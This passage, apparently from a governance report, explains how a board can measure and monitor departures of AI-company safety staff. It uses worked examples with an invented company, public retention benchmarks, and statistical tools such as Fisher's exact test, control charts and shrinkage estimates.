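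Managers can still distort earlier ratings. The Seattle Times saw correspondence in which a former Amazon manager described adjusting ratings so that enough people fell into the lowest category. A manager may also rate a safety researcher poorly for being difficult when the researcher only objected to a release. Using the better of the last two ratings would partly protect against both problems, especially if different managers wrote them.

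A workable rule for an AI company would therefore count a voluntary departure as regretted if either of the person's last two ratings before notice was satisfactory or better. It would also count anyone whose role had no trained substitute on January 1 and anyone too new to have been rated. Someone in human resources who doesn't report to the head of research or the head of safety should apply the rule, because the head of research might want the figure low and the head of safety might want it high to argue for a larger budget. Either could ask for an exception in writing, but the board's safety committee would decide, and the report would give the number of exceptions.

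### One year under three rules

Suppose the invented company begins the year with three safety teams of 20 people each, covering alignment, evaluations and safeguards. All 60 work mainly on safety, as do 24 engineers in product teams. The company's roster has 60 roles, of which 50 are in the safety teams, including all 20 in alignment, and ten are in product teams. To keep the arithmetic simple, the company immediately replaces everyone who leaves with someone who does the same work.

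On July 1, the company dissolves the alignment team and moves its 20 members to product teams. Twelve still work mainly on safety, and eight do other work. Eleven people leave the company during the year. Five of them had been on the alignment team, and all five leave after July 1.

| | Named team | Half of working time | Roster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three evaluations and safeguards staff, employed since before January | 3 | 3 | 3 |
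| One evaluator hired in February | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Three former alignment researchers still working mainly on safety | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Two former alignment researchers moved to other work | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| One safety engineer in a product team | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| One product researcher who resigned over safety | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Departures counted** | **4** | **8** | **9** |
| **Headcount** | **50** | **80** | **60** |
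| **Attrition rate** | **8%** | **10%** | **15%** |
| **Rate including transfers out** | **48%** | **20%** | **25%** |

Under the named-team rule, the headcount is 60 for half the year and 40 for the other half, which averages 50. Under the working-time rule, it is 84 and then 76, an average of 80. The roster stays at 60 because nobody can come off it during the year.

The named-team rule gives the lowest rate because the company dissolved the team with the most departures before those people left. If transfers count as losses, the same rule gives the highest rate, because all 20 alignment researchers left a named team, making the rate (4 + 20)/50, or 48%. That overstates the damage, because 12 of the 20 were still doing safety work. Under the working-time rule, only the eight who changed work count as transfers, so the rate is (8 + 8)/80, or 20%. On the roster, two of those eight are also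 among the nine leavers, so counting each person once gives 15 losses out of 60, or 25%.

The regretted rate also depends on definitions. Suppose the company dismissed one of the nine roster members who left and paid another to leave, while the other seven resigned. If every resignation counts as regretted, the rate is 7/60, or about 12%. Six of the seven had satisfactory ratings, and the seventh had poor ratings and a trained deputy, so the rate under the rule based on ratings and substitutes is 6/60, or 10%. If only people whom managers later say they would rehire count, and there are three of them, the rate is 3/60, or 5%.

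### How a company could game the figures

Someone who wanted a lower departure rate could count a stable group as safety staff. If the company had added a 40-person anti-spam team to its list of safety teams in January, and none of them had left, the named-team rate would have fallen from 8% to 4/90, or about 4%. Such a change may be honest, since preventing misuse is part of safety. For the first year after any change to the list, the company can calculate the rate under both the old and new lists, so that directors see both the 8% and the 4%.

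Executives could also move people out of a safety team before they resign, as happened at the invented company, perhaps without meaning to hide anything. Counting everyone as safety staff for twelve months after a move, as with the roster, would correct for this. Under the named-team rule, it would restore the 20 alignment researchers to the headcount for the second half of the year and add their five resignations to the departures. The rate would rise from 8% to 9/60, or 15%.

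A headcount reconciliation would reveal the move even without that follow-up. The number of people at the start of the year, plus hires and transfers in, minus departures and transfers out, has to equal the number at the end. For the three safety teams, that is 60 + 4 − 4 − 20 = 40. The 20 transfers out would be hard for a director to miss, whereas the 8% rate alone might suggest a quiet year. Internal auditors can check the departures against the payroll, which a manager can't easily alter.

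The easiest way to manipulate the count is to label exits "not regretted", because this requires no reorganisation. Some companies give managers a reason to do it. According to the documents the Seattle Times saw, Amazon aimed for 6% of its office employees to leave each year as unregretted attrition, and Griffin reported in *Meta is planning to cut 5% of lowest performers, memo shows* that Meta expected to reach 10% "non-regrettable" attrition in one performance cycle. If a resignation can count towards such a target, a manager who labels it unregretted has one fewer person to push out. A company with such a target should exempt its safety staff and show directors how many leavers had satisfactory ratings but a "not regretted" label from their manager. The invented company had three, half of its regretted departures.

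A manager could get around the ratings rule by starting a formal process against a critic who seems likely to resign, because the exit would then count as involuntary. The report should give the last two ratings for everyone who left involuntarily, and any safety concern they had openly raised in the previous year. If someone had good reviews until they objected to a release and was gone three months later, the committee should look into the case itself, however the departure is classified.

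## Calculating departure rates and comparing them with other teams

Once a company has decided which departures to count, it has to divide their number by some measure of how many people could have left. On a fast-growing team, different measures give very different rates.

### Attrition rates and person-years

The attrition rate is the number of departures in a year divided by average headcount. The simplest average is the midpoint between the headcounts at the start and end of the year. Suppose a safety team starts the year with 20 people, loses six of them, and hires 26, ending with 40. Its average headcount is 30, so its attrition rate is 6/30, or 20%.

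This average is reasonable if the new people arrived steadily through the year. If all 26 started on December 1, the team had 20 people or fewer for eleven months, and an average of 30 is much too high. Counting person-years avoids the problem. A person-year is one person employed for one year, so someone who joins on July 1 contributes half a person-year by December 31. The formula becomes:

departure rate = departures ÷ person-years

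If people joined and left steadily, the 14 who stayed contributed 14 person-years, the six leavers about three and the 26 newcomers about 13. Six departures in those 30 person-years is again a rate of 20 per 100. If the newcomers all started on December 1, they contributed only about two person-years, so the total falls to about 19 and the rate rises to 31 per 100.

Boards can also use person-years to compare a quarter with a year. If three of 60 people leave in a quarter, that is three departures in 15 person-years, or 20 per 100 person-years. A director who saw only "5% this quarter" beside "15% last year" might wrongly think the departure rate had fallen.

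At a rate of 20 departures per 100 person-years, about 18% of a group will leave within a year, rather than 20%, because fewer people remain to resign as the year goes on. The gap is smaller at lower rates.

### How hiring hides losses

The growing team's 20% attrition rate understates the loss among its original 20 members. All six people who left came from that group, which lost 30% of its members. The original members left at a rate of 35 per 100 person-years (six departures in 17 person-years), and the newcomers at a rate of zero. The overall rate averages the two groups' rates.

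Companies commonly make new employees wait a year for their first shares, so newcomers often have a financial reason to stay at least that long. Rapid hiring therefore adds many person-years in which few people leave, which lowers the departure rate even if nothing has improved for anyone else. The January 1 roster avoids this because it excludes people hired later. In this example it would give 30%, which is the better figure for a safety committee worried about losing the people who built its tests.

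The effect could be large at a frontier developer. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026) reports an estimate by the investor Paul Kedrosky that the median Anthropic employee has worked there for about nine months. If so, more than half the staff have been there for less than a year, and the company's overall attrition rate would be a poor measure of departures among people who were there in 2024.

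Hiring distorts the arrivals-to-departures ratio even more, because it is the number of people hired divided by the number who left in the same period. Suppose two companies each start the year with 100 people and lose ten of them, or 10%. The first grows by 10%, so it hires 20 people and has a ratio of 2 to 1. The second doubles in size, so it hires 110 and has a ratio of 11 to 1.

In general, with growth and loss both measured as shares of the starting headcount:

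arrivals-to-departures ratio = 1 + (growth ÷ loss)

SignalFire's *Code, culture, and competitive edge* (2025), a report by a venture-capital firm that tracks careers through public profiles, treats a high ratio as a sign of both demand for engineers and success in keeping them. The ratio can't show how much of each. A director who also knows the growth rate can recover the loss by turning the formula round:

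loss = growth ÷ (ratio − 1)

For the company that doubled, this gives 100% ÷ 10, or 10%.

### The retention curve

A retention curve shows what percentage of a group of hires is still employed after each length of service. Unlike a yearly rate, it can show how long people stay before leaving. A sharp drop just after twelve months, for example, might mean that people were waiting for their first shares.

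Recent hires complicate the calculation because they have had less time to leave. Suppose the company has hired 20 safety staff over the past three years. Seven have left, two of them after six months, three after 12 months and two after 20 months. Of the 13 who remain, six have been there at least two years, four have been there 18 months and three have been there nine months.

The company might report retention of 65%, because 13 of 20 are still employed. That is too high for a two-year figure, because seven of the 13 haven't reached two years and some may leave before they do. It might instead exclude those seven and report that six of the other 13 stayed, or 46%. That is too low, because it leaves out the nine or 18 months that those seven have already stayed.

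The Kaplan-Meier estimate, which medical researchers use to study how long patients survive, includes everyone for as long as the company has observed them. It has four steps:

1. List the lengths of service at which someone left.
2. At each one, count the people who had served that long and were still employed just before the departure.
3. Work out what share of them stayed.
4. Multiply the shares together in order.

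| Months of service | Employed just before | Left | Share who stayed | Estimated retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20 | 2 | 18/20 = 90% | 90% |
| 12 | 15 | 3 | 12/15 = 80% | 90% × 80% = 72% |
| 20 | 8 | 2 | 6/8 = 75% | 72% × 75% = 54% |

Only 15 people are counted at 12 months because two had left and three had served only nine months so far. By 20 months another three had left, and the four people with 18 months' service are no longer counted. Estimated two-year retention is 54%.

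The method assumes that the seven newer hires will leave at the same rate as earlier hires did at each length of service. If the company has since cancelled the project that attracted the newer hires, 54% may be too high. The end of the curve is also based on very few people. If one more of the eight had left at 20 months, the estimate would have been 45%.

Directors can use the curve to compare people hired in different years at the same length of service. If 90% of the people hired in 2024 stayed for twelve months, but only 75% of those hired in 2025 did, something changed in the job or in the people the company hired.

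### The rate ratio

To compare safety staff with a comparator team, the company divides one departure rate by the other:

rate ratio = safety staff's departure rate ÷ comparator team's departure rate

Suppose the invented company's 60 safety staff had nine departures in 60 person-years, or 15 per 100 person-years. A comparison team of researchers and engineers who train the models had 18 departures in 200 person-years, or nine per 100. The rate ratio is 15/9, so safety staff left at about 1.7 times the comparison team's rate.

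*Bridging the Divide* (2025) uses the same kind of ratio to compare women and men in data science and AI. A ratio above 1 means that women have higher turnover. The paper defines turnover as changing job roles and attrition as leaving the industry. Under those definitions, a safety researcher who moved to a rival would not count towards attrition, so a board should check which departures an outside figure includes before comparing it with its own.

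Directors may find the difference in rates easier to understand as a number of people. At the comparator team's rate, 60 person-years would have produced 5.4 departures. Nine people left, about three or four more than that rate would predict. It would take a separate test to tell whether chance could explain a gap that small.

### Choosing a comparator team

The company-wide departure rate is a poor benchmark for a safety team because different occupations have different job markets. SignalFire (2026) reported that attrition at 12 large technology companies was about 9% for engineers and 13% for sales staff and designers. A safety team that lost 12% of its people would have a rate close to that of sales staff but a third higher than that of engineers.

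People who work on making models more capable are usually a good comparison group for safety staff, because they often have similar qualifications and the same rivals try to hire them. If the safety staff include many software engineers, the company can compare those engineers with other engineers, and the safety researchers with other researchers. It should count departures the same way in both groups, using a January 1 roster for each and the same test for whether a departure was voluntary.

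The rate ratio can fall because more people are leaving the comparator team. In *The Pulse*, a software engineering newsletter, Gergely describes how Meta laid off 10% of its staff and reassigned 20–30% of its software engineers to labelling data with almost no notice, which led to a wave of resignations. If something similar doubled the comparator team's rate from nine to 18 per 100 person-years, the rate ratio at the invented company would fall from 1.7 to 0.8, even though safety staff were leaving as fast as before. A board should therefore see both rates beside the ratio.

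The ratio can also miss a problem that affects all teams. If executives release a model despite a failed safety test, capability researchers may resign over it as well as safety staff. Both departure rates would rise, and the ratio might not change.

The company should name the comparison team before the year begins and keep it for several years. Otherwise, an executive with five plausible teams to choose from could wait for the results and pick the one that made the safety team's losses look normal.

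### Adjusting for tenure and seniority

Safety staff may leave more often simply because they have been at the company longer. At the invented company, the comparator team has been growing quickly, and 120 of its 200 person-years came from people in their first year. Only 15 of the safety staff's 60 did. The adjustment applies the comparator team's rate for each length of service to the safety staff:

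| Length of service | Comparator departures ÷ person-years | Comparator rate per 100 | Safety person-years | Expected safety departures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under one year | 6 ÷ 120 | 5 | 15 | 0.75 |
| One year or more | 12 ÷ 80 | 15 | 45 | 6.75 |
| **All** | **18 ÷ 200** | **9** | **60** | **7.5** |

If safety staff had left at the same rate as colleagues with similar lengths of service, the expected number of departures would have been 7.5. Nine left, so the adjusted ratio of actual to expected departures is 9/7.5, or 1.2. Most of the apparent gap came from the safety team's longer service.

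The same method works for the mix of seniority, which can shift within a few years. Human Resources Director's *Anthropic IPO filing flags talent and AI vendor risks for HR leaders* (2026) reports that junior employees' share of Anthropic's technical departments fell from 21% to 14% after early 2025. A shift of that size may have little effect on the overall departure rate. If junior staff left at 20% a year and everyone else at 10%, the rate would fall only from 12.1% to 11.4%.

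Adjusting for several factors at once is difficult with only 60 safety staff. Two length-of-service bands and three levels of seniority make six groups averaging ten people each, and some groups may have no departures. The company can instead match each safety employee with three people from the comparator team who have the same seniority and joined in the same quarter. Comparing the 60 safety staff with these 180 colleagues is also easier to explain to directors.

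### Vesting dates

AI companies pay much of their staff's compensation in shares that vest, or become the employee's property, in stages. Anyone who leaves early loses the unvested shares, so people often wait for a vesting date before they resign. Suppose 12 safety staff joined in the same month four years ago, and four of them leave just after their last large batch of shares vests. The safety team's departure rate would jump that quarter. But if five of 15 comparator staff with the same vesting date also left, both groups lost a third, and there is no need for a safety-specific explanation. Comparing people who joined in the same quarter removes most of this vesting effect.

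A stock-market listing, such as the one Anthropic is planning, can have a similar effect, because employees who have been waiting to sell their shares may leave once they can. People who joined early may have far more to sell than recent hires, which is another reason to match by joining date.

Vesting dates can also make a departure more informative. A researcher who resigns a month before a large batch of shares vests gives up money they could have had by waiting. Salib's argument that leaving is costly applies especially strongly to that researcher, so the company should record the value of the shares each leaver gave up.

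### Outside demand

A comparator team corrects for recruiting by rivals only if the rivals want staff from both teams equally, and they may not. Brandom (2026), in *The AI lab revolving door spins ever faster*, reported that Anthropic was still hiring alignment researchers away from OpenAI, including Andrea Vallone, a senior safety research lead. Comparing OpenAI's safety staff with its capability researchers would not have removed the effect of that recruiting.

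Companies can also hold departures down with money or contracts. *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025) says that OpenAI reportedly offered some researchers retention bonuses of more than $2 million and additional shares worth $20 million or more to stop them joining a rival. Google DeepMind reportedly barred some researchers from working for competitors for six to 12 months after they left. If a company makes retention offers to capability researchers but not to safety staff, the rate ratio will rise even if both groups are equally happy. The board should see how many people in each group received outside offers, how many received counteroffers and how many accepted them.

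The committee can also ask for separate rates for people who joined rivals and people who did not. Suppose five of the nine safety leavers joined rivals, as did ten of the 18 leavers in the comparison group. The share is the same in both groups, so rival recruiting alone doesn't obviously explain the safety team's higher rate. The company should not exclude the five from that rate, because some researchers move to a rival they think takes safety more seriously, and those are the departures the committee most wants to know about.

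### What the public benchmarks measure

The best-known retention figures for AI companies come from SignalFire (2025). It reported two-year retention of 80% at Anthropic, 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. If people are equally likely to leave in each year, the yearly retention rate is the square root of the two-year rate. For Anthropic that is √0.80, or about 89%, so about 11% leave each year. For OpenAI it is √0.67, or about 82%, so about 18% leave each year.

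Press accounts disagree about which employees these figures cover. Jackson described the Anthropic group as people hired between 2021 and early 2023, while Nolan's 2025 article described it as people hired over the last two years. If they had joined steadily over those two years, they would have had only about a year on average to leave, and 80% retention would imply a yearly loss of about 21%. SignalFire's own wording supports the lower figure, since it refers to employees hired at least two years ago who were still there at the end of their second year.

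That group was small at Anthropic. The Information reported that the company grew from 85 employees to 300 during one year, apparently 2023. In a group of about 85 people, the two-point gap between Anthropic and DeepMind is about two people. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) also warned that small headcounts and short histories made retention at Anthropic and OpenAI hard to assess.

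SignalFire left the new AI companies out of its longer-term analysis for lack of data. At the technology companies it included, the share of engineers who stayed four years fell from nearly 59% in 2015 to just over 52% in 2024. Those shares are equivalent to yearly losses of about 12% and 15%, so OpenAI's 18% is high but not extraordinary for the industry.

Zeki Data, a British firm, published more recent figures on 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering roles at ten companies, using public information compiled in August 2026. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports the firm's ratios of arrivals to departures, which the table shows alongside the older data.

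| Company | Two-year retention, from SignalFire | Equivalent yearly loss | Zeki's arrivals-to-departures ratio, from Nolan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% | 22 to 1 (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% | About 2 to 1 (third quarter of 2026) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% | 5.7 to 1 (2025) |
| Meta | 64% | 20% | 3 to 1 (2025) |

Zeki's ratios make the companies look much further apart than the retention figures do, partly because Anthropic grew faster. Zeki put the annual growth of research and engineering staff at 152% at Anthropic and 97% at OpenAI. With those figures, the formula for loss gives 152% ÷ 21, or about 7% of starting headcount, at Anthropic, and 97% ÷ 4.7, or about 21%, at OpenAI. Anthropic therefore seems to have kept more of its people, but even if it had lost them at OpenAI's rate, its faster growth would have given it a ratio of about 8 to 1. These are rough estimates,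 because the growth rates are averages over several years and the ratios cover only 2025.

DeepMind's ratio is harder to interpret because it covers a single quarter, which wasn't over when Zeki compiled its data. The ratio of arrivals to departures was about 12 to 1 in the second quarter of 2023. A company that loses 1% of its staff every quarter has a ratio of 12 to 1 when it grows by 11% a quarter, and 2 to 1 when it grows by 1%. The fall in DeepMind's ratio could therefore reflect slower hiring as well as more departures. Google also merged its Brain research team into DeepMind in the second quarter of 2023, which would have inflated that quarter's ratio if Zeki counted the people who moved as new arrivals.

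Different datasets can give very different figures for the same company. OODA Loop's *Anthropic’s Quiet Edge in the AI Talent War* gives SignalFire's 2025 ratios of engineers hired to engineers lost as 2.68 at Anthropic, 2.18 at OpenAI, 2.07 at Meta and 1.17 at Google. Zeki's ratio for Anthropic is eight times as high. SignalFire and Zeki count different jobs over different periods, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap. If Anthropic's engineering staff grew by 152% in a year, a ratio of 2.68 would mean that it lost the equivalent of 90% of its starting engineers, which is hard to reconcile with SignalFire's own finding of 80% retention over two years.

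Both firms rely on public information, much of which people write about themselves and may be slow to update. Jackson mentions two engineers who reportedly left Anthropic for Meta without changing their profiles. Someone serving a DeepMind non-compete on full pay might also appear to work there for months after they stopped. Errors like these matter most for small groups, and neither firm reports safety staff separately. SignalFire's figure for Meta covers the whole company because Meta's AI staff have no separate company profile on LinkedIn.

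Safety staff make up a small share of these workforces. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026), the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson estimated how many people worked full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, gives the total as about 373 of more than 11,000 employees, or 3.4%, and notes that the column didn't define safety work. If all 373 had left in one year, the four companies' combined attrition rate would have risen by only about three percentage points.

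*Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports the only public departure figure found for safety staff alone. In it, a former OpenAI researcher estimated that nearly half the staff who had once worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most tasks) had left. To convert this kind of estimate into a yearly rate, a board would need to know how long the departures took. Losing half the original group over one year is a 50% yearly loss, but losing half over two years is a yearly loss of about 29%.

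## How much a handful of departures can show

A small safety team can have a bad year for departures even if nothing has changed at the company. Suppose a team starts every year with 20 people, each with a 15% chance of leaving that year. It will lose an average of three people a year, but it will lose exactly three in only about one year in four. Five or more people will leave in about 17% of years, and nobody will leave in about 4%.

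These figures come from the binomial distribution, which gives the chance of each possible number of departures if everyone is equally likely to leave and decides independently:

chance of k departures = C(20, k) × 0.15^k × 0.85^(20 − k)

C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from 20. For k = 6 it is 38,760, and the formula gives a 4.5% chance of exactly six departures. Adding the chances of seven through 20 departures gives about 7% for six or more.

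### False alarms and missed alarms

If the directors decide in advance to investigate any year in which six or more people leave, they will investigate about one normal year in 15 (7%) for no reason. If the true rate doubles to 30%, the team will lose an average of six people a year, but six or more will leave in only about 58% of years, so the directors will miss the change in the other 42%.

| Departures that trigger an investigation | False alarms (true rate 15%) | Doublings detected (true rate 30%) |
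|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 17% | 76% |
| 6 or more | 7% | 58% |
| 7 or more | 2% | 39% |
| 8 or more | 0.6% | 23% |

A lower threshold catches more real changes but also produces more false alarms. With only 20 people and one year of data, no threshold does well on both.

A false alarm rate of 7% means that 7% of normal years produce an alarm, not that 7% of alarms are false. In *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?*, a report for the Royal Statistical Society on nurses and doctors suspected of killing patients, Green, Gill and colleagues (2022) warn courts about this kind of mistake. The chance that a nurse is innocent depends on how rare such killers are, as well as on how likely so many deaths would be if the nurse were innocent. For the safety team, suppose the departure rate really doubles in one year out of ten. In 100 years, the ten bad years will produce about six alarms and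 the 90 normal years will also produce about six, so an alarm will be right only about half the time.

Hospital boards also have to judge whether a rise in a small number is more than chance. *Comparison of control charts for monitoring clinical performance using binary data* (Neuburger, Walker and colleagues, 2017) cites a review of 1,488 charts used by 30 English hospital boards. Only 6% of the charts included limits showing how much variation to expect from chance.

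### The range around a rate

If three people on a team of 20 leave, the company knows it lost 15% of the team, but it doesn't know the underlying rate, meaning the share it would lose on average if the same conditions continued for many years. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of underlying rates that are reasonably compatible with what happened. For three departures out of 20, the exact interval runs from about 3% to 38%.

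The lower end of the interval, 3.2%, is the rate at which three or more departures would have only a 2.5% chance. Any lower rate would make three departures surprisingly many. The upper end, 37.9%, is the rate at which three or fewer would have only a 2.5% chance, and any higher rate would make three surprisingly few. NIST's *Confidence intervals*, a page in the US standards institute's statistics handbook, uses the same method for a factory that finds four faulty items in a sample of 20. Its 90% interval runs from 7% to 40%.

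Many people learn a simpler formula that adds and subtracts the same margin. For three departures out of 20, it gives an interval from slightly below zero to 31%, although a negative departure rate is impossible. The exact method guarantees that, over repeated use, at least 95% of its intervals would contain the true rate. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (Thulin, 2013) explains that this guarantee makes the intervals wider. The Wilson method, an approximation that NIST's handbook also describes, would give 5% to 36%. Neither the exact interval nor the Wilson interval is narrow enough for a board to tell whether its safety team was unusually stable or losing a third of its people every year.

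If six of 20 safety staff leave in a year, the exact 95% confidence interval for the annual departure rate is 12% to 54%. That range includes the normal rate of 15%, so even a year with twice the usual number of departures is compatible with no change in the underlying rate.

### Comparing the team with a larger one

The company should name a comparator team before the year begins, so that it can later check whether 15% was still the normal departure rate that year. Suppose six of the 20 safety staff and 12 of the 80 people in the comparator team left. The rates are 30% and 15%, so the rate ratio is 2.

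| | Left | Stayed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety team | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Comparator team | 12 | 68 | 80 |
| **Both** | **18** | **82** | **100** |

Fisher's exact test gives the chance of a gap at least this large if the team someone worked on made no difference:

1. Treat the 18 leavers as fixed, and imagine picking 20 of the 100 people at random to be the safety team. On average, 3.6 of the 20 would be leavers.
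2. Count all the ways to pick 20 people from 100. There are about 5.36 × 10^20.
3. Count the ways to pick exactly six of the 18 leavers and 14 of the 82 people who stayed. There are 18,564 × (2.20 × 10^15), or about 4.08 × 10^19.
4. Divide the second count by the first. The chance of exactly six leavers is 7.6%.
5. Do the same for larger numbers. The chance is 2.6% for seven and 0.8% for eight or more, which brings the total to about 11%.

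The result, 11%, is the p-value. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant only if the p-value is below 5%, so this difference is not significant. If the directors would have been just as interested in an unusually low number of departures, they should also count the equally unlikely low results, which raises the p-value to 19%. With seven safety departures instead of six, the one-sided p-value would have been just under 5%.

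A larger comparator team would help only a little. If it had thousands of members and 15% of them left, the p-value would fall to about 7%, the same as the false alarm rate for six departures. The main limit is the size of the safety team. Green and colleagues illustrate the effect of sample size with invented patient data. Doubling bad outcomes from five in 40 patients to ten in 40 gives a p-value of 0.15, but the same doubling from 50 in 400 to 100 in 400 gives 0.000006.

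Fisher's test suits small groups because it counts the possibilities directly instead of using an approximation that works best with large numbers. Cochrane's *Reviews of conditions with low event rates*, from a group that reviews evidence on skin disease, proposes it for any study with fewer than ten bad outcomes or fewer than 30 participants. A safety team of 20 would meet both conditions in most years.

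### Pooling several years

The simplest way to get more data is to combine years. If the team loses nine people in three years, that is nine departures in 60 person-years. The annual rate is still 15%, but the interval narrows to between 7% and 27%.

Alarms also become more reliable. If the directors investigate whenever 14 or more people leave in three years, they will have a false alarm in about 6% of three-year periods when the departure rate is normal. They will detect a doubled rate about 90% of the time if it lasts all three years.

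Pooling three years of departures can delay detection of a recent increase. If the rate was normal for two years and doubled only in the third, the chance of the three-year count reaching 14 is about 30%, much lower than the 58% for a single year's count. Pooling also assumes that the three years are comparable, which is doubtful if the team has changed its manager, its work and most of its members since the first year.

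*Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* (Hubig, Lack and Mansmann, 2020) suggests pooling data from several years for small hospitals. In its example, a hospital treats seven patients a year for a condition in which 1.25% of cases go badly. The hospital would have no bad outcomes in 92% of years. If the odds of a bad outcome doubled, it would still have none in 84% of years, and nobody could tell from one of those years that anything was wrong.

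### Measuring the time between departures

A company can also record the time between departures, so that each one provides information as soon as it happens. Hospitals do this for rare events on a type of control chart, a graph of results over time with limits that show how much variation to expect from chance. *Design, Use, and Performance of Statistical Control Charts for Clinical Process Improvement* (Benneyan, 2001) introduces such charts to doctors and managers. *Reducing Employee Injuries from Aggressive Patient Behavior at Children’s Hospital* describes a children's hospital that used one to track the days between serious staff injuries.

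At three departures a year, the average gap is about four months, but individual gaps vary a lot. If departures happen at random, about 11% of gaps last two weeks or less, and about 1% last 30 hours or less. If the departure rate doubled, only about 2% of gaps would be 30 hours or less, so a chart that flags gaps this short would almost never reveal the change.

Long gaps are more useful. At the normal rate, only about 1% of gaps would last 18 months, so a gap of that length would be good evidence that fewer people were leaving. Neuburger and colleagues found that a closely related chart, which counts the patients treated between bad outcomes, could detect falls in rare events but not rises, because its lower limit was at or near zero. For a safety committee, the chart is therefore better for checking whether a remedy has worked than for noticing a new problem.

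### Cumulative-sum charts

A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart keeps a running score that rises when someone leaves and falls when people stay. Small signs of trouble can therefore add up across months, or from December into January. Hubig and colleagues give the formula:

new score = the larger of 0 and (old score + weight)

The weights depend on the normal rate and the higher rate the company wants to detect. For the team of 20, each person's monthly chance of leaving is about 1.25% normally and 2.5% if the rate doubles. Each departure adds the natural logarithm of 2.5/1.25, or 0.69. Each person who stays for the month adds the logarithm of 97.5/98.75, or about −0.013, so a month in which everyone stays lowers the score by about 0.25. One departure therefore raises the score by almost as much as three months without departures lower it. With the weights scaled and rounded to whole numbers, the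 score rises by three points for each departure, falls by one point every month and never goes below zero.

Suppose the company sets the alarm at nine points. One person leaves in February, one in March, two in May and one in June. The score is 2 at the end of February, 4 in March, 3 in April, 8 in May and 10 in June, so the alarm goes off in June, after the fifth departure. If six people had instead left at two-month intervals from January to November, the score would have peaked at 7. The yearly count would have flagged the second pattern, but it would have flagged the first only if someone else had left before December.

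On average, this chart would give a false alarm about once every eight years and detect a doubled rate after about 16 months. It would detect about half of doublings within the first year, slightly fewer than the yearly count would, but often sooner. By the end of July, it would have detected about 27% of them, while only about 14% of teams with a doubled rate would have had a sixth departure.

Neuburger and colleagues compared several kinds of chart, each set to give about one false alarm per 10,000 patients. When the rate of bad outcomes rose from 10% to 20%, the CUSUM chart detected the rise after 70 patients on average, compared with 200 for a standard chart of percentages. A hospital may treat 70 patients in a few weeks, but the safety team needs three and a half years to accumulate 70 person-years. To get a timely warning, a board would have to accept far more false alarms than the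 hospitals did.

The other drawbacks are mostly practical. A director won't readily know what a score of 8 means, and someone has to choose the weights and the alarm level in advance. An alarm also doesn't identify the cause. *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, which applied the method to newborn babies' health scores, advises investigators to check the accuracy of the data first. At an AI company, that might mean checking whether the personnel department had recorded five transfers as resignations.

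### Borrowing from the company-wide rate

If six of 20 people leave, the observed rate is 30%, but the directors probably shouldn't believe that the underlying rate is that high. They also know that 15% is normal at the company, and that some teams will have unusually bad years by chance. Shrinkage combines the two by moving the team's rate towards the company-wide one:

adjusted rate = (prior departures + team's departures) ÷ (prior person-years + team's person-years)

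The "prior" is imaginary earlier data that represents what the directors believed before the year began. They might treat the company-wide rate of 15% as equivalent to six departures in 40 person-years. If the team then has six departures in 20 person-years (counting everyone as employed for the full year, for simplicity), the adjusted rate is 12/60, or 20%. This estimate is more cautious than the team's unadjusted 30%, but still above the company-wide rate.

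The result depends heavily on the size of the prior. A prior of 12 departures in 80 person-years would give an adjusted rate of 18%, while a prior of 1.5 departures in 10 person-years would give 25%. The company should base the prior on how much its teams' underlying departure rates have differed in the past, and fix it before seeing the year's figures. Otherwise, an executive could make almost any bad year look ordinary by choosing a larger prior.

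Even a prior chosen in good faith can hide a real problem. If the safety team's true rate is 30% and it loses six people every year, the adjusted rate will be only 22.5% after two years of data and 24% after three. Shrinkage works best when a team resembles the others, and whether the safety team does is what a safety committee is trying to find out. If safety staff and the rest of the company have different job markets, the comparator team's rate is a better starting point. The board should also see the unadjusted rate.

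### When one departure leads to another

All these calculations assume that people decide independently whether to leave. In practice, a respected team leader may found a company and take three colleagues along, several people may resign over the same decision, or a group hired together may leave after their shares vest.

The best numbers on how departures spread come from *WHO IS LEAVING AND WHY?* (Sajjadiani, Kammeyer-Mueller and Benson, 2023), which followed 1,620 stores of a large retailer for 22 months. Each resignation led to an average of 0.23 further resignations, each dismissal to 0.17 and each layoff to 2.2. Layoffs had the quickest effect, while resignations had a moderate but lasting one. Departures of high performers mainly prompted other high performers to leave. According to a university press release on the study, *When employees leave their jobs, coworkers call it quits*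 (2023), dismissing a disruptive colleague could make people stay longer, but dismissing a high performer without a clear reason drove other high performers out.

If the figure of 0.23 held for a safety team, about one resignation in five would result from another. But safety researchers differ a lot from shop workers, and they may be more likely to follow colleagues who leave, because they know each other well and the same few companies want to hire them.

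Colleagues who haven't left yet may also influence whether people quit. In *Turnover contagion*, Felps, Mitchell and colleagues surveyed staff at a leisure company and a bank about how strongly their jobs and communities tied them to where they were, then tracked who quit. At the leisure company, a person's chance of quitting in a year fell from 15.4% to 8.5% if their colleagues' ties were one standard deviation stronger than average. At the bank, it fell from 12.9% to 4.2%, and colleagues' job hunting seemed to explain the link there. The researchers allowed for each person's own ties and satisfaction, but people in the same department also share a manager, and a bad manager could weaken everyone's ties at once.

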